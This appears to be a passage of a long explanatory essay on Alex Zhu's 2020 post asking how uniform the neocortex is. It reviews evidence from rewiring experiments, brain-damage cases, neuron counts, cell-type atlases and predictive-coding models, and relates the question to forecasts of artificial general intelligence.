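# "How Uniform Is the Neocortex?": Alex Zhu's 2020 post and the case for a common cortical algorithm

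## What does the post ask, and where did the idea come from?

Cortical uniformity is the hypothesis that all areas of the neocortex do basically the same kind of processing and differ mainly in their connections. The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Most of it has six layers of cells, and it takes part in perception, movement, planning and language. Anatomists divide it into areas, each with its own connections and typical role. For example, the primary visual cortex receives signals that start in the eyes, the motor cortex sends commands towards the muscles, and Broca's area helps to produce speech. If the hypothesis is right, these roles differ mainly because the areas are connected to different things, not because evolution gave each area its own machinery.

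In his May 2020 post *How uniform is the neocortex?*, Alex Zhu asked what the available evidence suggests about the hypothesis that one learning procedure runs throughout the neocortex. Zhu is an entrepreneur who writes as zhukeepa on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He was interested in forecasting when anyone could build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, and he treated the answer as one of several relevant facts. If the hypothesis is true, much of human intelligence might rest on something simple enough for engineers to match. Engineers may have a good deal more to find if there are instead dozens of procedures, each shaped over hundreds of millions of years.

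### Mountcastle's proposal

The idea goes back to Vernon Mountcastle (1918–2015), a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University. In 1957 he made his best-known discovery, that neurons in the cortex form vertical columns, which a National Academy of Sciences memoir (2024) calls groundbreaking. His *Dynamic Neuronal Operations within the Somatic Sensory Cortex* (1988) describes the evidence from the cortex that serves touch and body position. An electrode driven straight down from the surface meets, in layer after layer, neurons that respond to the same place on the body and the same kind of stimulus. An electrode pushed sideways passes through a block of similar neurons some 200 to 500 micrometres wide, then crosses abruptly into a block with different properties. Activity flows mostly up and down within a column and spreads only a little sideways. A column therefore looks like a small processing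 unit, and the neocortex like a great many of them side by side.

In 1978, Mountcastle proposed that the processing done by the modules of the neocortex is "qualitatively similar in all neocortical regions", which does not follow from their repeated structure alone. He made the proposal in his half of Edelman and Mountcastle's *The mindful brain*, a book that grew out of papers from a June 1977 study programme. The Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle*, a reference page on his work, reproduces the key passage. In his view, there is "nothing intrinsically motor" about the motor cortex and nothing intrinsically sensory about the sensory cortex. The idea appealed to working physiologists because working out the local circuit in one region would teach them something about every other region.

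He added that his idea had nothing to do with the psychologist Karl Lashley's "equipotentiality", roughly the view that one piece of cortex can stand in for another. Two areas could process signals in the same way and still be unable to swap jobs, because each would lack the other's connections.

Mountcastle expected modules to be similar within a single brain structure, such as the neocortex, but to differ in wiring and processing between major structures. He also did not know what the shared operation was. Ten years after the proposal, he wrote that "we cannot define in precise terms the functional operations" of any small piece of neocortex, and he listed as an open question whether those operations differ between areas. Even in the touch cortex, his speciality, he said it was unknown whether four neighbouring strips that receive different mixtures of signals from skin, joints and muscles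 also process those signals differently.

### Hawkins and the word "algorithm"

Jeff Hawkins, the engineer who invented the Palm Pilot handheld computer, popularized the proposal in his book *On Intelligence* (2004), where he called Mountcastle's essay "the Rosetta stone of neuroscience". Zhu's post takes its account of Mountcastle from the book, which it quotes at length.

As Hawkins reconstructs the reasoning, the same layers, cell types and connections appear throughout the neocortex, and the differences between regions are often so slight that trained anatomists disagree about them. So the regions probably all perform the same operation. A visual area is visual because of its links to other parts of the cortex and to the rest of the nervous system, and those links also explain the slight differences in appearance. Genes specify these links differently for each species and function. Hawkins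 concludes that the cortex must have an algorithm that can be stated without mentioning sight, hearing or any other sense.

"Algorithm" is Hawkins's word. The Information Philosopher objects that Mountcastle claimed only a similar processing function, and that calling it an algorithm treats the column as a unit of computation. The objection is fair, and it matters for Zhu's purposes because a programmer could hope to copy an algorithm, whereas "qualitatively similar" processing might be only a loose resemblance. The stronger reading caught on anyway. Dean, Corrado and Shlens, writing from Google in *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (2012), counted the single cortical algorithm among the ideas that had recently influenced computational neuroscience.

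### What exactly would be common?

In April 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then executive director of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, was drafting a blog post about transformative AI. He wanted to say that the human brain might do most of its important work with a few basic algorithms, and he asked Adam Marblestone, a neurotechnology researcher at MIT and an adviser to Open Philanthropy, whether this was consistent with neuroscience. Open Philanthropy published the exchange as *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky* (Marblestone and Karnofsky, 2016). Marblestone agreed that the question was open, but said the answer depended on the meaning of "algorithm". He distinguished three things that all areas of the cortex might share.

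One is a *common computation*, in which every area processes its data in the same way from moment to moment. Predictive coding, a theory Zhu discusses, would be an example. Each level of the cortex would predict the activity of the level below and pass the prediction errors upward, whether that activity represented edges, syllables or the position of a finger.

Another is a *common learning rule*, meaning that experience and training signals reshape the connections in every area in a similar way. Marblestone's example comes from artificial neural networks, which engineers usually train by backpropagation. This procedure traces an error at the output back through the layers and adjusts each connection according to how much it contributed to the error. The same procedure can train one network to label photographs and another to choose moves in Go, and the two finished networks will compute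 very different things.

The weakest claim is that cortical areas share a *common communication interface*. They exchange signals in one format, whatever goes on inside them, much as a telephone and a weather station can use the same internet protocol while running unrelated programs. *My computational framework for the brain* (Steven Byrnes, 2020) describes a candidate format. On a theory Byrnes favours, all signals entering the neocortex, and many of those passing between its areas, are re-encoded as sparse codes, which are patterns that overlap little and have only a few neurons active at a time. Byrnes also thinks the neocortex starts out as a blank slate and learns, but the areas could share a format even if that were false.

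Backpropagation shows that systems can share a learning rule without sharing a computation. The reverse is also possible. Suppose every cortical area subtracted a prediction from its input, but the visual areas adjusted their connections to fit the statistics of images while the motor areas adjusted theirs to increase reward. The areas would then share a computation but use different learning rules. Even areas that compute or learn in the same way might need some translation between their signals, so neither similarity guarantees a common interface.

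Marblestone ranked the interface as the most plausible of the three senses, the learning rule next and the computation last, and he thought Hawkins had mixed up the computation and the learning rule. His own view was unsettled. He had written an essay questioning uniformity with the psychologist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Tom Dean. By 2016 he was working on another, which proposed that the brain has at least one powerful general learning mechanism, something like a biological version of backpropagation, and that different parts of the brain train on different "cost functions", the measures of error that learning tries to reduce. Whether to call such a cortex uniform is partly a choice of words, but someone trying to build one would have to find the cost functions as well as the learning rule.

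Marblestone also pointed out that a uniform cortex would not mean a uniform brain. The basal ganglia (heavily involved in decisions and in learning from reward), the thalamus (which routes information over long distances) and the hippocampus (memory and navigation) would still need explaining. He added that a "small" number of algorithms could be twenty or thirty, so someone could reject cortical uniformity and still believe in a short list of algorithms. He thought he might hold this view himself, to the extent that he had a defined opinion when no detailed wiring maps across cortical areas existed to check it against.

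*Survey on cortical uniformity*, a later LessWrong project, asked six experts how uniform the cortex is. One objected to the framing, replying that the first two questions were incompatible with a "developmental plasticity" viewpoint.

Zhu does not clearly distinguish a common computation from a common learning rule. The post introduces Mountcastle's hypothesis as a single data-processing algorithm, which sounds like a common computation, but later argues for "a general learning algorithm", which is closer to a common learning rule. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other. The learning rule arguably matters more for AGI, since a builder who had it could rely on data for much of the rest.

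### The post and the framework around it

Zhu meant the post as part of a larger project, which he laid out in early 2020 in *My current framework for thinking about AGI timelines*. He writes there that at the beginning of 2017, someone he deeply trusted said there was a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, while many experts thought it was decades away. Zhu left the startup he had co-founded and spent three years asking every sensible person he could find who had a view. He came away thinking that the available considerations were indecisive and that nobody really knew. One difficulty was that the relevant fields, including deep learning (training many-layered artificial neural networks on data) and comparative neuroanatomy, differ greatly, and he knew of no careful thinker with expertise in all of them.

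He did notice that certain background questions kept coming up. People would tell him that their forecasts would change significantly if their minds changed on one of these. He listed eight:

1. How special are human brains among animal brains?
2. How uniform is the neocortex?
3. Are innate abilities, such as a readiness for language, just shortcuts to what people could have learned anyway?
4. Are mammalian brains all doing the same thing at different scales?
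5. How simple is the simplest brain that could be scaled up?
6. How close are researchers to reproducing simple biological brains?
7. Does a small set of principles explain human cognition?
8. How well can human designers compete with evolution at making general intelligences?

A post on each of the eight variables was to follow over the coming weeks, then two concluding posts, one on how the variables combine and one on Zhu's own timelines. Two of the eight appeared, one on human and animal brains on 1 April 2020 and one on the neocortex on 4 May. The later posts that link back to the framework include neither conclusion and nothing on the other six variables. This leaves a gap in the argument, because Zhu would have said in the first conclusion how much a uniform cortex should change a forecast.

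A commenter on the framework post found its list of variables too narrow. Nearly all of them concern biology and how hard AGI would be to build, the commenter wrote, while the date AGI arrives also depends on how much effort people put in and how favourable the conditions are. The missing variables included investment, the pace of improvement in computer hardware, government regulation, military interest and the chance of another "AI winter", a period when funding and enthusiasm dry up. Zhu had picked his eight variables to explain disagreements between forecasters, and the commenter conceded having no particular reason to think the missing ones would do that any better. But the list does leave out a good deal of what determines the date, and the commenter expected the omissions to matter more the further ahead one looks.

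Zhu starts from experiments and medical cases in which a piece of cortex takes on unfamiliar input or a new job, which suggest to him that the tissue is general-purpose. He sees an alternative explanation, that each area carries several built-in programs and its input merely selects one, as a stem cell's surroundings determine what it becomes. He thinks the success of deep learning favors the general-purpose explanation, because one general method had matched or beaten people at tasks as different as classifying images and playing Go. If simple, general learning algorithms exist at all, the cortex is more likely to use one. He offers predictive coding as a candidate for what the cortex might be doing everywhere. Zhu ends up leaning towards uniformity, with two reservations. The deep learning argument holds only to the extent that artificial networks resemble the cortex, and although he considers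 the resemblance deep, he puts off defending it. He is also "confused" about how much physiological evidence there is for predictive coding.

In the framework post, Zhu described himself as "a math competition junkie, an entrepreneur, and a hippie", said he was not an expert on any of the topics, and warned that his analyses might contain mistakes. He asked readers of the neocortex post to point out any mistakes and add considerations he had missed.

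### Reception

Jacob Cannell had already written about the subject on LessWrong in 2015, in a post that Zhu credits with inspiring much of his thinking, and Byrnes had defended uniformity there in 2019. Byrnes (2020) returned to the subject in *Gary Marcus vs Cortical Uniformity* the month after Zhu's post. He later added a warning at the top that the piece contained mistakes and confusions from early in his study of neuroscience.

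Zhu's post did well by LessWrong's standards. The site's *Neocortex* page shows a score of 81 and 24 comments. A moderator curated the post, highlighting its collaborative spirit and its relevance to AI timelines. It was also a finalist in the site's review of 2020 posts. According to *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* (2022), 400 posts were nominated, and the 121 that received at least one written review went to a final vote, in which 211 users took part. *Book Launch* (2023) lists Zhu's post under "Timelines & Takeoff" in *The Carving of Reality*, a printed collection of 43 essays by 29 authors.

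*2020 Review Article* (2022), a survey of posts from 2020, says Zhu concluded that uniformity is plausible, which is about right. One LessWrong reviewer drew a bolder conclusion, writing that the post had first persuaded them that a simple architecture could become AGI if scaled up enough, and that later developments seemed to support this. But Zhu had reasoned in the opposite direction, from the success of artificial networks to a conclusion about the brain.

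## Does its input decide what a piece of cortex does?

If every cortical area runs the same procedure, an area should be able to process input that normally goes elsewhere. Much of the evidence in *How uniform is the neocortex?* comes from cases where this happens. In cross-modal plasticity, input from one sense takes over a cortical area that normally serves another. Zhu found such cases "pretty compelling" evidence that the cortex processes data in a general-purpose way, and cited an experiment on ferrets.

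Such evidence can mislead in two ways. An area might use unfamiliar input without processing it the way the usual area would. Or it might have been receiving a little of that input all along, in which case it has learned less than it seems to have.

### Ferrets that see with their auditory cortex

Signals from the eyes and ears reach the cortex through the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. One part of the thalamus passes visual signals to the visual cortex, and another passes sound signals to the auditory cortex. The review *Cortical GABAergic Interneurons in Cross-Modal Plasticity following Early Blindness* describes how researchers learned to send visual signals along the auditory route. Schneider destroyed part of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure where many fibres from the retina end, in newborn hamsters. Retinal fibres then grew into places that normally receive little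 or no visual input. Frost, in hamsters, and Mriganka Sur, in ferrets, also cut the fibres that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus. Retinal fibres grew into the auditory thalamus, which sent visual signals on to the auditory cortex by its usual route. A similar operation directs retinal fibres into the part of the thalamus that handles touch. The surgeon does not operate on the cortex in either case.

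For *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000) operated on six ferrets one day after birth, before fibres from the thalamus had grown into the cortex proper. They raised the animals to adulthood and used eleven normal ferrets for comparison. They showed four of the rewired animals stripes at various angles and measured changes in the light reflected from the auditory cortex, which track the activity of the neurons beneath.

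In normal visual cortex, neurons that prefer the same angle sit together, and in places the preferred angles fan out around a point, forming a "pinwheel". The rewired auditory cortex had both features, and its neurons were as selective about angle as those in normal visual cortex. The auditory cortex of two normal ferrets did not respond to the stripes. Sharma and colleagues also injected a tracer into the rewired cortex, counted the patches of connected cells, and found that the sideways connections had changed.

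| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selectivity for angle | Sharp | Equally sharp | No visual response |
| Pinwheels per square millimetre | 4.5 | 1.1 | No visual response |
| Patches of connected cells per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Regularity of the connections | Highest | Intermediate | Lowest |

The map was cruder than a normal one. It had a quarter of the usual density of pinwheels, and its clusters of neurons tuned to similar orientations were larger and less evenly spaced. Sur told MIT News that there was "less graceful organization" in the rewired cortex.

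A commenter on Zhu's post had raised this possibility, arguing that the auditory cortex need not form a map like the one the visual cortex would have formed from the same input. The commenter also doubted that the rewired cortex had learned the edge detection that young mammals normally learn. The ferret results partly support the first point, but the sharp tuning of the ferrets' neurons is evidence against the second. The map may be cruder because of poorer signals rather than the auditory cortex itself, since most of the retinal fibres that reach it come from a different class of cell from those that supply the visual cortex. Sharma and colleagues thought the differences suggested limits on what neural activity can shape, but they found the similarities remarkable given the difference in input.

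None of this shows whether the ferrets saw the stripes or heard them. According to a Georgia State University account of the research, the traditional view is that activity in the auditory cortex should always produce a sensation of sound, just as pressing on a closed eyelid produces flashes of light. Sarah Pallas started a behavioural test of this view in Sur's laboratory, and Laurie von Melchner completed it.

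Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) explains that the experimenters rewired only one side of each ferret's brain. They trained the ferrets to go left when a light appeared to the normal side of the brain and right when they heard a sound. Then they showed a light to the rewired side. A ferret that experienced the light as more like a sound should have gone right, but the animals went left. Destroying the visual thalamus on the rewired side made little difference, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex left the animals much worse at responding to light and no worse at responding to sound, so they had been using that cortex to process the light.

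The ferrets could also tell finer stripes from coarser ones through the rewired pathway, though their acuity was lower than normal. *Multiple Routes to Animal Consciousness*, a philosophical article, accepts an argument that this vision was too degraded to count as the same function as normal sight. That is a strict standard for testing whether cortical areas share an algorithm, because two areas could follow the same procedure and still produce results of different quality if one had worse input.

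Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, make a more useful criticism. They reserve "reorganisation" for cases in which an area receives new input, performs a new computation on it, and thereby affects behaviour. The ferrets had new input and new orientation maps, but the main behavioural task only required them to detect a light, which an animal could do without an orientation map. Makin and Krakauer also point out that the original experimenters themselves gave a modest explanation, that primary sensory areas "perform certain similar, stereotypical operations on input regardless of modality".

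That explanation is close to Mountcastle's proposal, but restricted to the primary sensory areas, where sensory signals first arrive in the cortex. The primary visual and auditory areas already have a similar layout. In both, fibres from the thalamus enter the fourth layer, local circuits amplify their signals, and neighbouring cells inhibit one another. Makin and Krakauer call it an open question whether the experiment would have worked in the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and lacks this layout. The ferret experiment is good evidence that two primary sensory areas can do much the same job, but it provides very little evidence about planning or language.

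### Was a visual program already there?

Zhu's stem-cell alternative, in which input only selects one of several built-in programs, could also explain the ferret results. A rewired ferret's auditory cortex would then have switched on an evolved visual program, and the result would not be evidence for general-purpose learning. Zhu's main answer comes from deep learning, but some of the rewiring experiments are also directly relevant.

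If visual input gives tissue a visual identity, the tissue that receives it should start to resemble visual tissue. Ellsworth (2004), in *Intrinsic Constraints on Cross-modal Plasticity*, a doctoral thesis from Sur's laboratory, looked for this change in mice. Ellsworth identified genes that are more active in either the visual or the auditory thalamus, then cut off the auditory thalamus from its normal input so that retinal fibres would grow in. The auditory thalamus kept its auditory pattern of gene activity. The arrangement of its cells may also resist change. The review *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging* reports that this arrangement stayed normal in the rewired ferrets, even though the retinal fibres separated by eye as they do in the visual thalamus.

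This counts against a complete change of identity in the thalamus, though the cortex could behave differently. The ferrets' crude maps do not settle the question either, because they might come from a general learner that began with auditory wiring or from a visual program that the unusual input only partly switched on.

Ellsworth's other results suggest that the receiving tissue also shapes the outcome. The auditory thalamus contains a gradient of ephrins, proteins that guide growing nerve fibres by repelling them, and the incoming retinal fibres used this gradient to arrange themselves. In mice bred without two of the ephrins, the fibres spread more widely. The tissue's connections matter too. Normal mice learn to fear sounds faster than lights, perhaps because the auditory thalamus connects directly to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. The rewired mice learned to fear a light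 faster than normal mice did, so visual signals that take the auditory route seem to gain the same advantage. A signal's effect therefore depends on where the tissue sends its output as well as on the input itself.

### Kittens, stripes and learning algorithms

Zhu also cites cats that saw only horizontal edges early in life and could not make out vertical edges later. He takes this to mean that sensory abilities come from general-purpose processing of whatever data an animal receives. The commenter drew the opposite conclusion, that an ability must be innate if it depends on a window in infancy and an adult cannot recover it.

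Neither inference is safe. A fixed window suggests that genes help control when an animal can learn something, but it does not show how much of the content they supply. An animal can also lose an innate ability through disuse, so a deficit after abnormal rearing does not show that experience built the ability.

Sharma and colleagues raise the latter problem in discussing earlier research. Raising animals surrounded by stripes or stitching their eyelids shut can weaken or alter the selectivity of neurons in the visual cortex. But many such experiments begin after some selectivity and a map have formed, so they test what maintains the map, not what creates it. In other experiments, researchers closed an animal's eyes in alternation so that both eyes never saw anything at the same time. The orientation maps for the two eyes still matched precisely, so some researchers proposed that the map depends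 on a built-in scaffold of connections. The ferret experiment is better evidence for Zhu's case than the striped-kitten experiments because the unusual input arrived before the circuits had formed.

Zhu also compares the cortex with unsupervised learning algorithms, which look for patterns in data without being given the right answers. He writes that several different algorithms find much the same patterns as the primary sensory areas when they work on the same data. For instance, an algorithm that processes photographs might come to respond to edges at particular angles, as neurons in the visual cortex do. He concludes that the cortical areas and the algorithms are all doing some form of general-purpose pattern recognition.

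The match suggests that a neuron's preferences could come from the data, without separate genetic instructions. It is weak evidence for a *common* algorithm, though, because if many different algorithms arrive at the same patterns, two cortical areas that learn in different ways could too. Like the ferret experiment, the comparison also covers only primary sensory areas.

### Life with half a brain

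The most dramatic case on Zhu's list is a man who had the left half of his brain surgically removed when he was five. He had above-average intelligence, graduated from college and held a steady job. Zhu argues that this would be possible only if the right half could take on the functions of the left.

Even if that is true, the right half may not have learned to do anything foreign to it. The commenter compared the hemispheres to lungs, since a person can live well with one lung without that lung taking on a new function. The commenter expected that a child who lost all of one kind of cortex, such as the visual cortex on both sides, would suffer lasting damage even if surgeons rerouted the input.

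Language is the obvious test of the comparison because it usually depends more on the left hemisphere. Makin and Krakauer describe brain scans in which ordinary people doing a language task also use the matching regions on the right, though less strongly. One person born without a left temporal lobe processed language entirely in those right-hemisphere regions. Some studies have also found delayed or impaired language in children after a stroke around birth, whichever side it damaged, as one would expect if both sides normally contribute. The right hemisphere seems to be involved in language already, which makes it less surprising that it could take over in the person without a left temporal lobe. Most babies who have a stroke around birth, however, develop lifelong disabilities.

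Evidence from patients like Zhu's is also hard to interpret because the removed hemisphere was diseased, and the healthy one may have begun to compensate long before the operation. Burke, Kupers and Ptito (2012), in *Adaptive Neuroplastic Responses in Early and Late Hemispherectomized Monkeys*, avoided this problem by studying monkeys with no earlier neurological illness. Monkeys that lost a hemisphere early in life still recovered significant function, so earlier disease does not fully explain the recovery. But having a region take over from its mirror image is about the easiest test of cortical uniformity.

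### Braille, echoes and latent input

Zhu notes that blind people can use their visual cortex to read Braille and to echolocate, although it did not evolve for either purpose. Echolocation means judging one's surroundings from echoes, and some blind people can discern texture and density this way.

To show that a cortical area has taken on a new function, researchers have to rule out that it was already performing that function to a small degree. Makin and Krakauer give an example from mice, whose touch cortex has a separate patch for each whisker. Researchers destroyed one patch with a small stroke and plucked the other whiskers, forcing the mice to rely on the whisker that patch had served. Neighbouring patches seemed to take over because neurons in them that were already tuned to that whisker responded to it more strongly. No other neurons became tuned to it.

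Some of the best evidence for a real takeover in blind people comes from magnetic pulses that briefly disrupt the cortex under the skull. In one experiment, pulses over the visual cortex doubled the errors that blind readers made in Braille. Makin and Krakauer are wary of this result because pulses over the visual cortex did more harm than pulses over the part of the touch cortex that serves the reading hand, which would be odd if the visual cortex were merely helping with touch. In a later study, pulses over the visual cortex disrupted blind people's processing of word meanings, so the Braille errors may have had more to do with language than with touch. A language role would be an even bigger change of function for the visual cortex, and would support Zhu's case. But the pulses can affect tissue well beyond their target, and Makin and Krakauer find no decisive evidence that the primary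 visual cortex takes on such high-level tasks.

In their account, most of the unusual activity occurs in higher visual areas, which often respond to touch and sound in sighted people too. For example, when sighted people who had learned Braille read with their fingers, they activated an area that normally responds to written words. One sighted commenter on Zhu's post reported having learned to echolocate. If that is accurate, echolocation does not require a visual cortex deprived of visual input.

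The higher areas also tend to keep their specialities in people born blind, even though the information arrives through a different sense. One area responds to the sight of bodies in sighted people, and in blind people it responds when they feel models of hands. In another study, researchers compared how part of the visual cortex represents categories of natural objects in people blind from early life, who heard sounds, and in sighted people, who saw pictures. The categories that produced similar activity in one group tended to do so in the other.

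Experiments on deaf cats follow the same pattern and allow a more direct test, because researchers can switch off an area temporarily by cooling it. One area of the auditory cortex normally helps cats locate sounds. Cooling it in three cats deafened soon after birth left them almost unable to locate *visual* targets on the side opposite the cooled area, but had no such effect in hearing cats. The area was still used for locating things, but by sight instead of sound. Cooling the primary auditory cortex did not affect the deaf cats' vision, so that area had not become visual.

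The ferrets' primary auditory cortex did come to process visual signals, but only after surgery rerouted fibres from the retina into the auditory thalamus. Deafness does not reroute those fibres, so it is a weak test of whether the area could process visual signals if it received them.

Children who gain sight late are also a problem for the idea that other senses take over unused visual cortex. Surgeons have removed dense cataracts, present since birth, from children as old as twelve. The children could see something immediately and even experienced some common visual illusions, so other senses had evidently not taken over their visual cortex permanently. Some light may have reached the children through the cataracts and helped their visual circuits develop, although a study in fish found that working visual circuits can develop without any activity to guide them.

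### Is a fixed role compatible with a common algorithm?

Makin and Krakauer conclude that the cortex never has the open-ended flexibility that people infer from these cases, even early in development. An area that processes information about bodies continues to do so whether that information comes from the eyes or the fingers. If they are right, Zhu's claim that input data largely determine cortical function is too strong.

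Cortical uniformity could still be true. Makin and Krakauer often explain a supposed takeover by saying that the area performs a general computation that never depended on one sense. Someone who believes in a common algorithm could agree, because an area that already runs the right procedure would not have to reorganise.

The dispute is then about why an area has its particular role. Makin and Krakauer use the idea of a "connectional fingerprint", on which an area's function depends on both its outside connections and its internal properties. Someone who believes the cortex is uniform would attribute the function almost entirely to the connections. The body area might deal with bodies because of the regions it exchanges signals with, or because its own circuits are specially suited to bodies. Studies of blind people cannot easily distinguish these explanations, because the connections and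 the specialized circuits may both be in place from birth. To separate them, researchers would have to change an area's connections and leave its tissue alone. Sur's group came close to doing that in ferrets, but with two areas that were similar to begin with.

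## Is the cortex built alike everywhere, and does it run one algorithm?

The two areas in the ferret experiment had similar layouts before the surgery. If the rest of the neocortex shares that layout, the result might generalise. *How uniform is the neocortex?* relies on Hawkins's description of the anatomy for the claim that the layout is shared. Zhu gives no measurements, but anatomists have made many.

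### Counting neurons

Rockel, Hiorns and Powell (1980), in *The Basic Uniformity in Structure of the Neocortex*, counted the neurons in strips of tissue 30 micrometres wide and 25 micrometres thick, running from the surface of the cortex down to the white matter. They sampled six areas in mice, rats, cats, macaques and humans. Almost everywhere the count was about 110, even where the cortex was thicker or the neurons were more spread out. The exception was the primary visual cortex of primates, which had about two and a half times as many.

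Other researchers disputed this result for about thirty years. *Structural uniformity of neocortex, revisited* (Carlo and Stevens, 2013) then repeated the experiments with modern sampling methods and confirmed the original counts.

Studies that cover more species or more of the cortex have found less uniformity. Herculano-Houzel, Collins and colleagues (2008), in *The basic nonuniformity of the cerebral cortex*, compared nine primate species and the tree shrew, and found that the number of neurons under a square millimetre of surface varied threefold. The range is wider across mammals. *The elephant brain in numbers* gives averages of 10,752 for the elephant, 80,064 for humans and 122,998 for the squirrel monkey. But variation within a single brain matters more here, because two species could have very different cortices that were each uniform.

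Cahalane, Charvet and Finlay (2012), in *Systematic, balancing gradients in neuron density and number across the primate isocortex*, looked for such variation in Collins and colleagues' neuron counts from across the whole cortical sheet. In a baboon and a galago, a small primate, the number of neurons under each unit of surface area rose roughly fivefold from the front of the cortex to the back. Cortical thickness varied only about twofold, because neurons are packed more tightly where there are more of them. Cahalane and colleagues suggest this is why the gradient had escaped notice.

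The two sides conflict most sharply over the mouse, where both counted some of the same regions. Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos (2013), in *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, divided the mouse cortex into 18 areas, broke each into a suspension of loose cell nuclei, and counted the nuclei that carried a marker for neurons. The counts ranged from 24,891 neurons per square millimetre in the orbital cortex, at the front, to 111,319 in the part of the touch cortex that serves the limbs. The table converts the 1980 strip counts to the same unit. The 1980 tissue shrank during preparation, which inflates that column, so the figures can be fairly compared only within each column.

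| Mouse area | Neurons per mm², Rockel and colleagues | Neurons per mm², Herculano-Houzel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Frontal | 148,000 | 42,000 |
| Parietal | 140,000 | 60,000 |
| Motor | 146,000 | 67,000 |
| Touch | 149,000 | 84,000 (face), 111,000 (limbs) |
| Primary visual | 150,000 | 91,000 |

The two teams may have drawn the boundaries of these areas differently, but that seems unlikely to explain why one found almost no variation across them and the other found more than twofold variation. The evidence now favours variation. The data showing it come from whole cortices rather than small blocks, and Cahalane and colleagues also found the front-to-back trend in neuron density when they examined sections from four more monkey species under a microscope.

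This variation in cell density is weaker evidence against cortical uniformity than it sounds, because an engineer can train a wide artificial network and a narrow one by the same procedure. Byrnes compares the differences in density to "hyperparameters", the settings an engineer chooses before training, and expects them to affect how well an area does a job more than whether it can do it. A single developmental process could also produce much of the variation. In primates, the back of the cortex produces neurons for longer than the front, by up to three weeks in macaques.

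### Cell types

Differences in the kinds of neuron are potentially more serious. The best-known comparison, *Shared and distinct transcriptomic cell types across neocortical areas* (2018), covers 23,822 cells from two areas at opposite ends of the mouse cortex, the primary visual cortex and a motor area near the front. It sorts the cells into 133 types according to which genes were active in them. Nearly all the types of inhibitory neuron, which dampen the activity of other neurons, appeared in both areas. But most types of excitatory neuron, which drive other neurons and carry the cortex's long-distance signals, appeared in only one.

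So Hawkins was about half right that the same cell types exist throughout. But the two areas were as far apart as possible. Later researchers sampled the cortex between them and found that one set of cell types shades gradually into the other (*An atlas of cortical arealization identifies dynamic molecular signatures*). Jorstad, Close and colleagues (2023) report something similar in people in *Transcriptomic cytoarchitecture reveals principles of human neocortex organization*. The proportions of cell types and the activity of their genes change systematically from front to back, with some regional peculiarities. The primary visual cortex again stands out because its fourth layer has excitatory cell types that exist nowhere else in the cortex.

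The arealization atlas cites work showing that neurons in the visual and prefrontal cortex are already distinct soon after they form, though other kinds of cell showed no such robust difference. If differences appear that early, a believer in uniformity can't fully explain them by saying that the areas start out identical and their inputs make them different.

Neurons also vary in shape. *The large numbers of minicolumns in the primary visual cortex* describes studies of monkeys in which third-layer neurons have small, simple input branches in the primary visual cortex. In areas further forward, these branches are larger, divide more and are more densely covered in contact points. A neuron with more contact points can combine more signals.

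These findings bear on the canonical microcircuit, a proposed wiring pattern that repeats across the neocortex. In one version, each narrow vertical cylinder of cells contains a fixed mix of neuron types with standard connections. The minicolumn paper concludes that recent work has not supported this. There may still be some looser regularity. Chen, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Organizational Principles of the Primate Cerebral Cortex at the Single‐Cell Level*, mapped more than 25 million neurons across the whole macaque cortex and found over three-quarters of them in distinct clusters, in which different cell types tend to occur together. But the locations of cells don't show how they are wired.

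### Would the same circuit do the same thing?

Even if the cortex had the same structure everywhere, we still wouldn't know whether it runs a single algorithm. Dean and colleagues list the claim that regular structure implies a single algorithm as one of their three controversial hypotheses, and a simple example shows why it is controversial. Suppose a neuron has two inputs, each of strength 1. If it fires when its total input reaches 2, it detects that both inputs are active, and if it fires at 1, it detects that at least one is. The two versions would look the same in an anatomist's diagram, though they compute different things.

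Circuits that look different can also carry out the same procedure, so differences in anatomy don't rule out a common algorithm. Anatomy is therefore indirect evidence at best. It would help to propose specifically what the shared circuit does, and then look for signs of it in the activity of neurons.

### Predictive coding, step by step

Zhu's candidate is predictive coding. The following is a stripped-down version of the classic model that Rao and Ballard published in 1999.

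Suppose one level holds an estimate, r, of how strongly some feature is present, such as an edge. A connection of strength w turns the estimate into a prediction about the level below, whose actual activity is x. Then:

- prediction = w × r
- error = x − prediction
- new r = r + s × w × error, where s is a small step size

Let w = 2, r = 3, x = 10 and s = 0.1. The prediction is 6, so the error is 4, and r rises by 0.1 × 2 × 4 = 0.8 to reach 3.8. The next prediction is 7.6, and the error falls to 2.4. After enough rounds, r settles at 5, where the prediction matches the input.

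The full theory also has a level above, which predicts r. Suppose it predicts 3 and the two errors count equally. The estimate then stops moving when the pull from below equals the pull from above, which happens when 2 × (10 − 2r) = r − 3. This gives r = 4.6, which is between the 5 that the input alone would give and the 3 predicted from above. If the input were less reliable, as in fog, its error would count for less and the estimate would be closer to 3.

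Learning changes the connection as well as the estimate, moving w slightly after each episode in proportion to error × r, so that the next prediction starts out better. If every area worked like this, the cortex would have both a common computation (the rapid adjustment of r) and a common learning rule (the slow adjustment of w).

Andre Bastos and colleagues mapped the scheme onto the layers of the cortex in a 2012 paper, *Canonical Microcircuits for Predictive Coding*, which *Survey on cortical uniformity* cites as an argument for uniformity. In their proposal, neurons in the upper layers carry errors forward to the next area, and neurons in the deep layers carry predictions back. This would explain why the same layers recur across areas, and physiologists can look for these signals in the layers where the proposal places them.

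### Are there error neurons?

Zhu thought there was physiological evidence for predictive coding in the visual and auditory cortex, but he knew only of a theoretical account for the prefrontal cortex. He linked to two reviews of the physiology but said he didn't really know how to interpret them. His enthusiasm came more from perceptual experiences, such as looking at a picture that seems to be meaningless blotches until you learn what it shows, and then finding the object obvious.

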